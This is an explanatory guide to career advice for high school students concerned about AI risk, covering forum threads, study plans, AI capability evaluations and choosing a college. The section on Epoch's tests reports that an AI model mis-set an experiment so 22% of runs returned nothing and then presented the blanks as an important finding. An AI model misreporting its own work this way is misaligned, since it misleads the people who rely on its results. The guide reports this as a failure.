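# Career advice for high school students concerned about AI risk

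## Who asks for this advice, who gives it, and how far to trust it

High school students who fear that advanced AI will lead to catastrophe have to decide what to study, where to study it, and whether to start a degree at all. Some ask strangers on the internet. The replies and the guides that careers organisations publish now make up a sizeable body of advice, though much of it is aimed at undergraduates and working adults.

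AI risk usually means the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, including human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers nonprofit that many students worried about AI risk read, lists several such dangers, including AI systems that seek power for themselves, small groups of people who use AI to take control, and biological threats that AI makes easier to create. AI safety is the technical, policy and organisational work meant to reduce AI risk. Alignment is the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The nonprofit estimates that only a few thousand people work on making advanced AI go well, compared with millions who work on conventional social issues. The field's small size makes it easier for a teenager to believe that one more person would matter.

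Much of the advice depends on timelines, which are people's estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) or a similar milestone will arrive. AGI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A short timeline means AGI by about 2030, and a medium timeline means AGI in the early to middle 2030s. A sixteen-year-old in late 2026 who starts a four-year university degree at eighteen will graduate in 2032, which is after AGI would arrive on a short timeline.

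Work on AI risk is more varied than many newcomers expect. According to *AI safety technical research career review*, technical researchers generally work as scientists or engineers at the major AI companies, in universities or in independent nonprofits, and the jobs can be very hard to get. Others work on policy, either inside government or trying to influence it. In the May 2026 interview *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, reports that many of the employers the organisation surveyed named operations as their worst shortage. Operations staff include managers, accountants, and people who can hire staff and find an office. Communications, which includes press work and writing about AI for the public, is another large gap. Todd thinks people can move into such roles within a couple of months without a background in AI. His estimate assumes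 work experience, and high school students usually have little.

Two forums host most of the conversations described here. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others. LessWrong serves the rationalists, a related community whose members want to reason more accurately and have worried about AI for a long time. Anyone can post on either site, and people who work at AI safety organisations read and reply, which is much of the appeal for a seventeen-year-old who knows nobody in the field.

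80,000 Hours is a more formal operation. Two students about to leave Oxford started it in 2011 and named it after the number of hours in a career, assuming 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. By early 2026 it had given one-to-one advice to more than 7,500 people. Its advisers often discuss career capital (the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make later work more effective) and personal fit (how well a person's abilities and interests suit a kind of work). The organisation has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, and in 80,000 Hours (2025) it announced that it would concentrate on AGI, which its staff thought companies could plausibly build by 2030. Several readers of the EA Forum were unhappy with the change. One had valued the organisation's ability to help people who weren't ready to commit to a single view of the world's problems, a group that includes many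 teenagers. The older material remains online, but students who want new research comparing AI with other causes will need another source.

School pupils are not its main audience in any case. It aims at students and professionals who are typically between 18 and 45.

### How the questions changed

In January 2021 Aaron, a high school senior in Arizona, introduced himself on the EA Forum. He had planned to become a software engineer, live cheaply, retire early and volunteer. Then he read about AI safety over the winter break. He also read on the 80,000 Hours site that researchers needed technical abilities at the level of a top-ten doctoral programme in computer science or mathematics, which he found "really scary and difficult". He was near the top of his class and already studying linear algebra. He asked whether someone like him could qualify, and whether the attempt was worth so many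 years when industry paid better.

The fullest reply came from another Aaron, who helped to run the forum. He argued that some competitive careers, such as professional sport or orchestral music, are risky because the training is worth little to people who don't succeed, but that someone who fails to get a position in AI safety still has skills that employers pay well for. He thought the student could therefore try, so long as he spent part of his time on things that industry wanted. The student could first test himself, without much commitment, by attending workshops and publishing ideas on the forums.

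This is a good argument, but it depends entirely on well-paid technical work being available as a fallback. People who asked later were less sure of that. In *Give me career advice*, a computer science undergraduate expecting to graduate in 2026 compared careers partly by how soon machines would take them over. Software engineering, which would let the student earn money to donate, looked likely to be automated early. Research at a leading AI company looked like the last job to be automated, but it conflicted with the student's values.

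By 2026 some people still at school had the same worry. A high school student who was about to study economics at a middling university wrote on LessWrong about wanting to switch to alignment or to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The student asked whether there was room for somebody at the 90th percentile of AI knowledge or only at the 98th, which someone could have asked in 2021. The student also asked how likely it was that all the work in the field would be automated anyway, "and I'm left holding the bag". The forum organiser's answer to Aaron does not help this student much, because the same automation could remove the fallback too.

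Two posts are little evidence of what most worried teenagers think, but they show why a student in 2026 should check advice from 2021 before relying on it, even if the person who gave it was careful and well informed.

### What kind of evidence the answers are

The people who reply are often only a year or two older than the person asking. In the LessWrong thread *College selection advice for technical alignment*, a student with a place at Harvard asked whether to apply elsewhere. Current Harvard and MIT students wrote several of the answers, and one of them cautioned that they had been there for only one semester. Another ran programmes for the AI safety groups at both universities, disclosed this as a source of "conflict of interest and insider knowledge", and recommended MIT, partly because its group was the weaker of the two and needed organisers.

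The writer deserves credit for that disclosure. Student groups do field-building, which means bringing more people into AI safety, so an organiser who advises a promising seventeen-year-old is often also recruiting. The two aims probably coincide in many cases, but the group loses a recruit when a student chooses another subject or city, even if the student would be happier there. *Are we cooked?* (edwardf8, 2026), an account of a workshop run by the Harvard and MIT groups, describes them as pivotal in drawing people into research and says that such groups get most of their money from effective altruist funders like Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so a student who checks a club organiser's advice against the 80,000 Hours website is not getting two fully independent opinions.

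Personal stories are limited evidence about which choice is better. In LessWrong's *High school advice* thread, one adult wishes they had taken the high school equivalency exam at 15 or 16 and left early, and wonders whether college was worth it either. Another regrets putting only about 15% effort into classes, because 25% would probably have earned perfect grades, which would have been useful later. Both may be right about themselves, but neither tried the alternative, and nobody in the thread can compare a group of students who left early with a similar group who stayed. The same limits apply to nearly everything people giving advice say about which choice made their career.

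People who got into AI safety also write more than people who did not. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, a set of interviews about how researchers entered the field, warns that its interviewees are not a random sample and that readers should consider survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from looking only at people who succeeded. Even if every researcher interviewed had spent a summer on an independent project, the interviews would not show how many others did the same and never found a job.

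There are also accounts from the other side. In *I got into AI at the worst time possible*, the writer wants more people to work on the problem but admits that part of them thinks "Oh, great. More competition." Green, writing on the EA Forum about changing careers in middle age, says other commenters seem to come from "a different universe of achievement", where a rejection from Harvard or Google just means an offer from somewhere similar. A pupil at an ordinary school could fairly say the same of many replies to teenagers.

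80,000 Hours has more evidence to draw on than a lone commenter, since its staff have interviewed hundreds of experts and advised thousands of people. However, its headline measure of success is that over 3,000 people say they significantly changed their plans because of it and expect to do more good as a result. This doesn't measure how their new careers turned out. 80,000 Hours published a collection of criticisms of its own work, *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020). In the introduction, its staff told readers never to put much weight on any single piece of advice and said that their own views would often prove mistaken. One critic on the EA Forum, lexande, suggested that effective altruists be more cautious about sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for general career advice.

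The answers still have some value. A current student knows whether professors let freshmen into advanced classes, and an operations manager knows what the job involves day to day. Those reports deserve a fair amount of trust, much more than claims about what would have happened on another path.

### Advice that suits somebody else

The adult who wished they had left school early cautioned that advice depends heavily on circumstances, and that for every good piece of advice there is someone who needs to hear the opposite. An undergraduate in the same thread, for example, had skipped honours mathematics to reach machine learning research sooner, was miserable before the end of the first year, and begged to be let back in. The student thought the original plan would probably have been close to perfect for a more practically minded person.

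In *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?* (2014), Scott Alexander observes that people tend to pick sources of advice that flatter what they already are. Dreamers read books that tell them to follow their dreams, while cautious people read about secure careers. He suggests that if roughly as many people need the opposite advice, and the reader found this advice by being a fan of whoever offers it, the opposite may deserve at least as much thought.

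A teenager who reads LessWrong because of AI risk meets the second condition, so a stranger there who urges more urgency or sacrifice may be addressing someone who already has plenty of both. Alexander concedes that the check has limits, since some advice is good for almost everyone. In an older LessWrong thread, *Advice for a Budding Rationalist*, a high school student asked, among other things, how best to work against existential risk, and one reply recommended sleep. The writer had assumed they were an exception until they kept notes on days after four hours of sleep and days after eight. Anyone can repeat that experiment within a couple of weeks, but a choice of degree can't be tested that way.

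### Groupthink and borrowed timelines

Some of the sharpest warnings about the forums appear on the forums themselves. One respondent in *High school advice*, who was still at school and already deeply involved in AI safety, warned other pupils that groupthink could skew their views during their formative years, even when their thinking seemed unaffected. The same person most regretted having been too insular, and urged readers to talk to people in the community, most of whom would not care about their age. Pupils can follow both pieces of advice at once, though it takes some effort.

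Another answerer explained the danger by saying that most people have habits that keep out strange ideas, much as an immune system keeps out disease. Learning to take arguments seriously weakens those habits, which lets in good ideas that others dismiss, but also bad ones.

People who joined effective altruism young tend to describe the experience warmly. In *Interviews with former EA teens*, one says that their life would have been much worse without these ideas, and another that they finally have plenty of friends. The interviewer recruited them by adding acquaintances to a group chat, so people who left unhappy were unlikely to be included. Even so, an anonymous professor in the chat worried about pushing effective altruism on high schoolers, who might take the idea of always doing the most good too far and become miserable. Celeste, who found the community at about 15 and recommends joining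 early, thinks it is almost always bad to belong to only one community.

A LessWrong exchange about choosing a college major shows how an asker's beliefs can shape the advice they receive. The asker, who liked pure mathematics and hoped to do alignment research, wanted to know what degree to take, if any. A commenter replied that this depended partly on how much time was left. The asker said that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would arrive around 2050. The commenter answered that university made sense in that case, because three years of well-chosen study should bring the asker up to the standard of MATS, the best-known of the fellowships in which newcomers spend some months doing AI safety research under a mentor. The commenter added that the degree would help the asker find ordinary work if money ran short.

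In the next reply, the asker mentioned that the people they talked to the most expected something nearer 2030. Those people mostly kept their reasons to themselves because they thought spreading them could speed up AI development. The asker doubted those reasons, then decided they had probably misjudged what the more optimistic researchers believed, and settled on 2040 instead.

The commenter immediately objected that the forecast had shortened by a decade after perhaps half an hour's thought, and that the reasoning seemed to rest entirely on what other people believed. If everyone forms views this way, the commenter argued, a change of mood can spread through a whole community, as it did with tulips and cryptocurrency. Someone who adopts another person's forecast also cannot tell which new evidence should change it. And because alignment researchers disagree, that person still has to choose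 whom to believe.

The asker replied that they had worked out their own view of the alignment problem but knew too little about machine learning to name a decade, so they had to defer on that one point. The commenter apologised and suggested learning enough machine learning to form a view, which might take six months.

Most high school students are in the asker's position, and many cannot spare the six months. *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, an essay by a university freshman, proposes the more modest step of finding out why people like Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known AI forecaster, believe what they do. Students are unlikely to out-predict him and don't need to try. Knowing the reasons behind such forecasts would have helped in the exchange about majors, where the case for university relied on a date that the asker abandoned one reply later.

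## What to study and which skills to build

The commenter who told a would-be alignment researcher that university made sense also suggested a degree in computer science and mathematics, built around whichever parts of John Wentworth's study guide the student found interesting. Wentworth is an alignment researcher who works mostly on theory, and his guide is a long annotated list of courses and textbooks for people who want to do similar work. Other researchers think students should learn much less before they start research. Nearly all of them write for undergraduates, so a 16-year-old has to work out which parts of their advice apply at school.

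### Broad foundations or early research

For high school, Wentworth recommends programming, calculus, probability and statistics, chemistry and physics. He thinks calculus and physics belong together, since calculus seems pointless without physics and physics is missing a large part without calculus. For university he adds linear algebra, differential equations, multivariable calculus, optimisation, Bayesian probability (which treats probabilities as degrees of belief), microeconomics and practice in writing proofs. He also lists subjects that few newcomers would expect, such as biology, game theory and control theory (the study of self-correcting devices like thermostats).

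He favours breadth because nobody yet understands the alignment problem. He reasons that if the field's usual tools were enough, the problem would not still be a mystery, so researchers need ideas from elsewhere. A first course in a subject provides much of the benefit because it teaches people what questions to ask and what to look up later. He suggests keeping ten or twenty hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them.

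Wentworth took five or six years to study the whole list, beginning in high school. He says nobody needs to study all of it and the advice is wrong for students who already struggle with a normal course load. One reader objected that the list was too long for anyone, and that a good mentor could pick out the parts each student needed. Wentworth says the guide reflects his own path into fairly theoretical work. Someone who wants to run experiments on existing AI models can skip a lot of it.

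A guide for undergraduates who want a doctorate in machine learning assumes they will work 50 hours a week, year-round, for four years, or roughly 10,000 hours. It recommends spending the first year on linear algebra, probability, multivariable calculus and programming, then learning deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and putting as many hours as possible into research. Admissions staff spend a few minutes on each application and care about research, recommendation letters and the overall grade average, but hardly look at individual courses. On this view, a student who spends 25 hours a week on a famously hard mathematics class is wasting time that could go into a paper. The guide suggests that talented mathematicians are especially likely to do this, because changing direction means becoming a beginner again.

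The same writer tells students to be wary of strategic advice from old professors, who built their careers when machine learning was far less competitive. The guide dates from about 2021, so the same caution applies to its advice.

Another guide for undergraduates, by a computer science doctoral student who majored in statistics, recommends choosing the major with the fewest unwanted required courses, learning standard prerequisites online, and using course projects to try out research ideas. It also advises against aiming for straight As, whereas the 10,000-hour guide recommends an average of at least 3.8 out of 4 and says anything under 3.6 makes admission hard. The advice to let grades slip does not suit school pupils, because universities choose applicants largely on grades and few 16-year-olds have a research paper to make up for poor ones.

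On most other points, the disagreement matters less at 16 than at 20. Wentworth and the 10,000-hour guide both begin with programming, calculus, probability and linear algebra, and both advise caution about advanced pure mathematics. Wentworth calls the usual first course in analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus, mostly useless except as practice in proofs. A pupil could follow either for about two years before having to choose between them.

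### Personal fit and non-technical work

The undergraduate in *High school advice* who skipped honours mathematics was trying to do roughly what the 10,000-hour guide recommends. The student found the machine learning courses dull and had trouble relating to most of the others in the AI programme, who were practical people, and nearly went through college with no friends and no useful work. After returning to honours mathematics, the student co-founded the college's AI safety club and started to think independently about questions in the field. Someone else in the thread rushed into robotics research and clubs, mostly hated them, and took a long time to notice.

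These two cases show that an efficient plan can fail if the student can't stand the work, though they don't show that mathematics is the better route. It helps to try the work before committing to a degree in it. On the EA Forum, a former public policy student described assuming that technical research was for other people. After spending some time on an introductory course and an open research problem, the student was surprised to find that they weren't a terrible fit.

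Interest can also come later. In the May 2026 80,000 Hours interview, Benjamin Todd describes Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and most wanted to stay in the field. She couldn't see how that would help many people, so she tried other things, including a job in evidence-based policy, which led her into AI policy. She later led the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and now finds the subject very interesting. Todd chose her example because it worked out, so it shows only that such a change is possible.

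Besides the shortages in operations and communications, Todd sees a large need for people in policy and government. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, for example, requires people who understand politics and institutions. Protecting against engineered pandemics mainly requires engineers and people who can build companies. Todd thinks many people still assume that AI risk means alignment and that only technical researchers can help.

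A pupil who is much better at history or economics than at mathematics has good reason to study those subjects. They can practise other skills at school by running a society with a budget, organising an event and getting people to attend, or writing for readers who have never heard of AI alignment.

### Whether AI makes these skills worthless

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recommended learning to code over learning other things. He argued that coding would help people keep up with events and get practical use out of AI, and that if AI ended the demand for programmers, that would be "the least of your worries". As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have proved major theorems. His first two reasons have held up fairly well. The third now looks weaker, because companies could stop hiring junior programmers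 while the rest of the economy carried on much as before, and new graduates would then have to worry about paying the rent.

A common reply is that AI will write the code but people will still decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill with eight open-ended machine learning tasks, such as choosing the data that a language model learns from. The AI being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, kept the same throughout, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard.

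Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. If the best expert used 40 hours of computing to reach a result, the model would typically match it in about 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because performance varied greatly between tasks. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has improved much more slowly.

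This is bad news for a student who hopes to earn a living by choosing routine experiments. But Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a problem and a quick, reliable score, so they didn't test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also barred the experts from using AI to design experiments, so the study can't show how an expert with AI help compares with AI alone.

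The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The experts with the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but none of the human submissions did either, so this finding doesn't show that people are more original.

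Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff. Epoch would have rejected the work or asked for changes on every task. It had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

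One of the failures is useful for anyone deciding what to learn. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the blanks as an important finding about what those models could do.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and again none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. But Hong and colleagues expect models to reach the standard on more tasks as they improve. Someone who is 16 now probably won't apply for a research job before the early 2030s, so the current gap isn't very reassuring.

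Computer scientists disagree about how students should respond to AI. In *AI is a Meteor. Don't be a Dinosaur*, Boaz Barak (2026) told Harvard's graduating class to master AI and use it as much as they could. He had found that many students used only a basic chatbot and had never tried coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves. Huck, a commenter who teaches computer science, replied that many students, including very good ones, were struggling to find jobs. Huck thought real expertise in computer science would give them a much better chance than skill with coding agents.

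The blank answers in Epoch's test support Huck. Someone who understands such experiments would ask why a fifth of the runs were empty, while someone who only knows how to prompt an AI might pass the report on. AI systems may also learn to catch these mistakes, which would make foundations less valuable in the job market. But mathematics takes years to learn, whereas a new AI tool takes days or weeks and may be out of date by the following year. Pupils should therefore spend most of their study time on foundations and pick up the tools along the way.

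### What a 16-year-old can start on

A sensible order for the mathematics is calculus first, alongside physics if the school offers it, then probability and statistics, then linear algebra, then multivariable calculus. All of these have a direct use in machine learning. A neural network turns lists of numbers into other lists by multiplying them by tables of numbers called matrices, which is linear algebra. Training then adjusts each number in the tables, known as a weight, by a rule from calculus:

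new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

The slope shows whether raising a weight would make a network's mistakes larger or smaller. Students need probability to judge whether one network is really better than another. They needn't be discouraged if they don't understand linear algebra at first. Wentworth went through three textbooks and several courses before he knew it well.

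Python is the obvious first programming language to learn because most machine learning code uses it. Wentworth recommends building as much of a neural network as possible from scratch, since many introductory courses only teach students to use ready-made parts.

A first experiment can be small. For example, a student could test whether a network trained to read handwritten digits will rely on a shortcut in the images. MNIST, a free collection of digit images, has 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and an ordinary laptop can train a small network on it in minutes. The student starts with a precise question: if every 7 in the training images has a white square in one corner, and no other digit does, will the network learn the shape of a 7 or just rely on the square? The student then writes down a prediction.

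The next step is to train five networks on the original pictures, changing only the random numbers each one starts from. If they score between 97.6% and 98.1% on the test pictures, luck alone can change the score by about half a point, so the pupil should not treat a smaller difference later as a real effect. The best experts in TasteVal made this check first.

The pupil then adds the square to the training 7s, trains five more networks, and tests both the new and original networks on 3s and 8s with a white square in the corner. If the new networks classify most of these as 7s and the original networks do not, the new ones have learned the shortcut. The original networks are needed for comparison because a white square might cause any network to make a few mistakes. The pupil can then put the square on only half of the training 7s, or a tenth, to see how often it has to appear for networks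 to learn the shortcut.

The write-up needs only a page or two. It should give the question, the prediction, the method, a chart of every run, not just the best one, and any explanation the pupil could not rule out. Researchers already know that networks learn shortcuts like this, so the result won't be new, but it is a small example of a real alignment problem, in which a system does well in training for the wrong reason. A coding agent could do the whole project in minutes, but the pupil will learn more by writing the first version alone and then using the agent to run variations and look for mistakes.

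Writing is useful practice even without an experiment. The doctoral student who majored in statistics thinks the most important advice in their guide is probably to read deeply about one narrow topic, and suggests that ambitious students write a survey of the research on it. A pupil could start by reading five papers and writing a blog post about them. One contributor to *High school advice* lists other projects that need no one's permission, such as a lunchtime club or a documentary, and notes that adults have much less time for them. The respondent who was still at school would be shocked if a pupil could not find a member of staff who shared their interest.

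### Programmes that accept teenagers

Non-Trivial runs free online research programmes for people aged 14 to 20 who have not started university. Its February and March 2026 programme accepted 532 of 3,823 applicants (13.9%). The typical successful applicant scored just below the 99.9th percentile for adults on a puzzle test. The 417 who finished rated their satisfaction at 8.4 out of 10. Those ratings don't measure whether the programme changed what students went on to do, and people this able might have done well without it. A rejection is even weaker evidence of how a student will do, especially one interested in policy or operations, because a puzzle test measures little of what those jobs require.

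The next deadline for the Non-Trivial Fellowship is 4 January 2027, according to its Scholarships360 page. Selected students receive $2,000 towards a project during an eight-week online course, and the best may receive another $10,000 and expert mentoring.

Leaf also runs online programmes open to teenagers in any country, though the timetable mainly suits people in Britain and the United States. SPARC in the United States and ESPR in Europe are residential summer camps for mathematically strong teenagers that teach reasoning as well as technical subjects. Applicants should check each programme's current ages, dates and costs, because funding can end quickly. Non-Trivial faced an unexpected budget gap when Good Ventures, a large foundation, stopped funding high school programmes, even though Non-Trivial's lead grantmaker at Open Philanthropy considered it cost-effective.

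## Choosing a college

In December 2022, the high school senior whose LessWrong thread drew replies from current Harvard and MIT students posted the same question on the EA Forum. The student wanted to work on alignment and had been admitted early to Harvard. They asked whether it was still worth applying to MIT, Stanford and Harvey Mudd, a small science and engineering college in California, as they had planned. Harvard's offer left them free to do so, but they despised writing applications, and the process had already hurt their mental health.

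They worried that Harvard might make them sit through courses in subjects they had already taught themselves, and that it was far from most of the alignment community, which seemed to be around San Francisco. They didn't need financial aid, and skipping college was not an option.

### The case for each college

Wentworth recommended MIT, Harvey Mudd, Caltech and Olin, an engineering college near Boston. Every student at these colleges must learn the core sciences, so a lecturer in a later course can assume that the whole class knows them. This fits his view that alignment researchers need ideas from many technical subjects. A former student of Pitzer, a liberal arts college next to Harvey Mudd, preferred colleges with few requirements, where students have more freedom to choose what to learn.

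Harvard's defenders mostly cited its student AI safety group. One organiser, who warned readers of their possible bias, thought no other college had a better community for students worried about AI. The organiser also acknowledged that Harvard's machine learning courses were out of date, that members had to teach themselves or each other, and that few professional researchers worked nearby. Bashkansky, a second-year student who also helped run the group, thought MIT's classes were somewhat better preparation for alignment but took more time. She suggested that the student put minimal effort into a few more applications, in case one of those colleges later turned out to suit them much better.

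The organiser who recommended MIT and declared a conflict of interest had also co-founded a Boston-area AI safety organisation. This person said that the MIT group needed help, and that MIT had a stronger computer science department, a nerdier culture and a degree that would impress alignment employers more. Students at either university would be in the same circle of AI safety friends anyway.

Two other people doubted that alignment should decide the choice. One had chosen colleges by their economics departments, expecting to become an academic economist, but did not become one. This person put the applicant's chance of ending up in alignment research at about 20% and thought most of the value of college came from the people there. The other had friends from Harvard, Yale, Princeton, MIT and Stanford, who sometimes compared their experiences. They found that the colleges differed in ways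 that mattered but weren't "deal-breaking". Their experiences varied most in how happy they had been and how many good friends they had made. This second person favored applying more widely, mainly so that the applicant could visit each college in April and pick the one they enjoyed most.

One more application seems worth the effort for that choice. An MIT student reported finishing MIT's application in a day because it asked for short answers instead of long essays. Three more applications would be harder to justify for someone whose health had already suffered.

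### Whether Harvard or MIT is more flexible

The applicant had heard that Harvard was the stricter of the two colleges, but several Harvard students said the opposite. Much of the confusion comes from mixing up prerequisites (courses a student must take before a harder one) with graduation requirements (courses everyone must take to get a degree).

Bashkansky called Harvard's prerequisites "merely suggestions" and said a quick email to the professor would get around them. Someone else said that Harvard's mathematics and computer science departments never enforced prerequisites, while MIT's computer science department did. But a first-semester MIT student asked to skip the prerequisites for two classes, and both professors agreed. A well-prepared student can probably take advanced classes early at either university.

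Graduation requirements differ more. A Harvard student studying computer science and mathematics said the college requires a handful of general courses, a language, and one course each in science, social science and the humanities. Some of these courses can be useful. A logic course taught by a mathematician could count as the humanities course, and a graduate course in game theory could count as the social science one. MIT requires a core of sciences such as physics, chemistry and biology, plus roughly one humanities course a semester. The MIT student called the general requirements a pain and said students could test out of only the most introductory classes.

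Wentworth likes MIT for those compulsory science courses. They are little burden to a student who wants to take physics and chemistry anyway. A student who has already covered the material, or who wants as much free time as possible for research, would be better off at Harvard. Harvard students can also take classes at MIT, and one of Bashkansky's friends had taken several graduate classes there. Both universities may have changed their rules since 2022, so applicants should check the current ones.

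### What a 20% chance implies

If the guess of 20% is right, an advantage that helps only in alignment research should count for a fifth of its size, because in four cases out of five the student will never use it. Debt counts in full, because the student has to repay it in any career. A more expensive college is then worth choosing for alignment only if

chance of working in alignment × value of the advantage there > extra cost

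Suppose the college that offers better preparation for alignment research would leave a student with $40,000 more debt. If the student has a 20% chance of becoming an alignment researcher, the better preparation would have to be worth $200,000 to an alignment researcher to break even, or $80,000 if the chance is 50%.

The 20% figure is one person's guess, based partly on their own change of plan. It is probably close for a typical 17-year-old with a definite career in mind, but a student who has already done some research and liked it could reasonably use a higher figure. Most of the advantages in the thread are also useful outside alignment. A strong computer science department, for example, also helps a future software engineer, so it shouldn't get the full discount.

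The choice of college can also change the chance that a student ends up doing alignment work. If joining a good safety group raised that chance from 20% to 30%, a student who thinks alignment work matters far more than their other options might accept quite a lot of debt. The argument against paying heavily is strongest when the benefit is narrow, such as being near one professor whose work the student admires at 17 but may not care about at 20.

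### Student safety groups

A recent Harvard graduate recalls that when they arrived, very few people on campus took AGI seriously, and those who did had hardly anyone to talk to. By the time they left, more than 100 students in Boston were considering work on AI safety. Their friends helped each other get jobs and follow through on their plans. The graduate counts the ten seconds they spent messaging a friend to apply to MATS among the most useful of their life, and strongly recommends that students who are alone with these worries find others who share them.

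This view comes from someone at the centre of an unusually successful group. A new computer science graduate in Canada, replying to the same account, had tried to interest their university's general AI club in the dangers of AI and now thought this was mostly a mistake. Most members had already made up their minds and saw machine learning as a useful career skill. Applicants should therefore ask what a club's members do before giving it much weight in their choice of college.

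In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) counted AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities as of July. They name the groups at MIT, Harvard and Berkeley as among the field's strongest sources of recruits. The universities they list as having no group include Duke, Johns Hopkins, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania, as well as Harvey Mudd, which was one of the applicant's options.

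Chin and Rodskog are looking for students to start new groups, so they have an incentive to stress how much groups achieve. They cite a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. But everyone in that survey worked in the field, so it has the same survivorship bias as the interviews with researchers.

Kairos is a nonprofit that funds and mentors student organisers, and it pays for Chin and Rodskog's project. It found about 80 people who took full-time AI safety jobs after its programmes, which include research training as well as support for student groups. Kairos believes it deserves much of the credit in a large share of these cases, but concedes that it is hard to be sure who would have taken such jobs anyway.

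The advice to choose MIT because its group needed organisers is also out of date. MIT's group is now one of the best known, so by the same reasoning a keen organiser would choose Harvey Mudd or Duke. That is a lot to ask of an 18-year-old. Chin and Rodskog warn that founders have to speak in public, become known as "the AI safety person" on campus and give up a lot of time, usually working alone at first. A student who mostly wants to learn would get more from an existing group.

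Groups also change quickly because their members graduate. Someone who is 16 now will start college in 2028, when most of the current organisers will have left. It makes sense to write to a group shortly before accepting an offer and ask who will run it next year.

### What selective colleges do for their students

Graduates of famous colleges do well partly because those colleges admit people who would have done well anywhere. To isolate the effect of the college itself, Dale and Krueger compared students who were accepted and rejected by similar sets of colleges but attended different ones. Those who went to more selective colleges did not earn more, although students from disadvantaged families appeared to benefit more from attending an elite college. The students had started college in 1976 and reported their own earnings in 1995. A follow-up, *Estimating the Return to College Selectivity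 over the Career*, added students who started in 1989 and used government earnings records.

The economist Caroline Hoxby, quoted in *Hoxby vs. Dale-Krueger on the Selectivity Premium*, calls the method "much less credible" than others. One possible problem is that people who turn down a more selective college are unusual. If they do so because they expect to succeed anyway, the comparison will understate the benefit of going. *The earnings payoff from attending a selective college* (2017) used more recent surveys of graduates and did find large gains in earnings.

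The best evidence comes from *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2026), which compared applicants admitted from the waiting lists of the eight Ivy League colleges, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago with applicants on the same lists who were not admitted. These colleges often fill their last few places for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as an orchestra's need for a particular instrument. Other elite colleges had been no more likely to admit the applicants who got in than those who did not, which suggests that the successful applicants were not simply stronger.

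Attending one of the 12 colleges instead of an average leading public university raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50% and nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school (from 6.2% to 11.7% in the 2023 draft by Chetty and colleagues). Students' average income rank rose by only about 3%. Most students therefore gained little income while a minority gained a lot, so these results can agree with Dale and Krueger's finding about average earnings.

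This research should mainly reassure the Harvard applicant. Harvard, MIT and Stanford are all among the 12, and applicants whose alternatives were about as good as the college that admitted them gained almost nothing from getting in. The research matters more to someone choosing between Harvard and a state university, especially if they want a doctorate from a leading department. Even then, about 88% of those who attended the elite colleges did not go on to an elite graduate school. Most students in the study started college between 2010 and 2015, so they looked for their first jobs before AI could do much of a junior employee's work.

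None of these studies measured whether graduates did anything useful about AI risk, and there seem to be no good public figures on where AI safety researchers went to college. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses LinkedIn profiles to follow more than 600 people who completed fellowships, but it focuses on the jobs they took afterwards. A list of researchers' colleges would also be hard to interpret. MIT would probably be near the top even if its teaching had no effect, because so many people who are good at mathematics go there.

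### Students the thread leaves out

Price is almost absent from the answers because the applicant needed no financial aid, but for most families it is one of the first things to settle. Poorer students may also have the most to gain from a selective college. Chetty and colleagues found that admission made a bigger difference to low- and middle-income applicants because their alternatives tended to be weaker colleges. Some rich private colleges give these students large grants, which can make them cheaper than a public university, so families should compare prices after aid. Many people enter AI safety through a short fellowship or a job at a small nonprofit, which a graduate with heavy debts may have to turn down.

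Visas get little attention. The Harvard graduate who praised the Boston community came from abroad and felt more or less forced to finish a degree to stay in the United States. International students need to find out what work their visa allows during and after the degree before they plan around an American job. Chetty and colleagues left out almost all international students, so the results may not apply to this group.

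Much of the thread is no use to someone applying in England, where students usually choose one subject before they arrive and study it for three years. They have few general requirements to avoid, but changing direction is harder, so the choice of course deserves more thought than in America.

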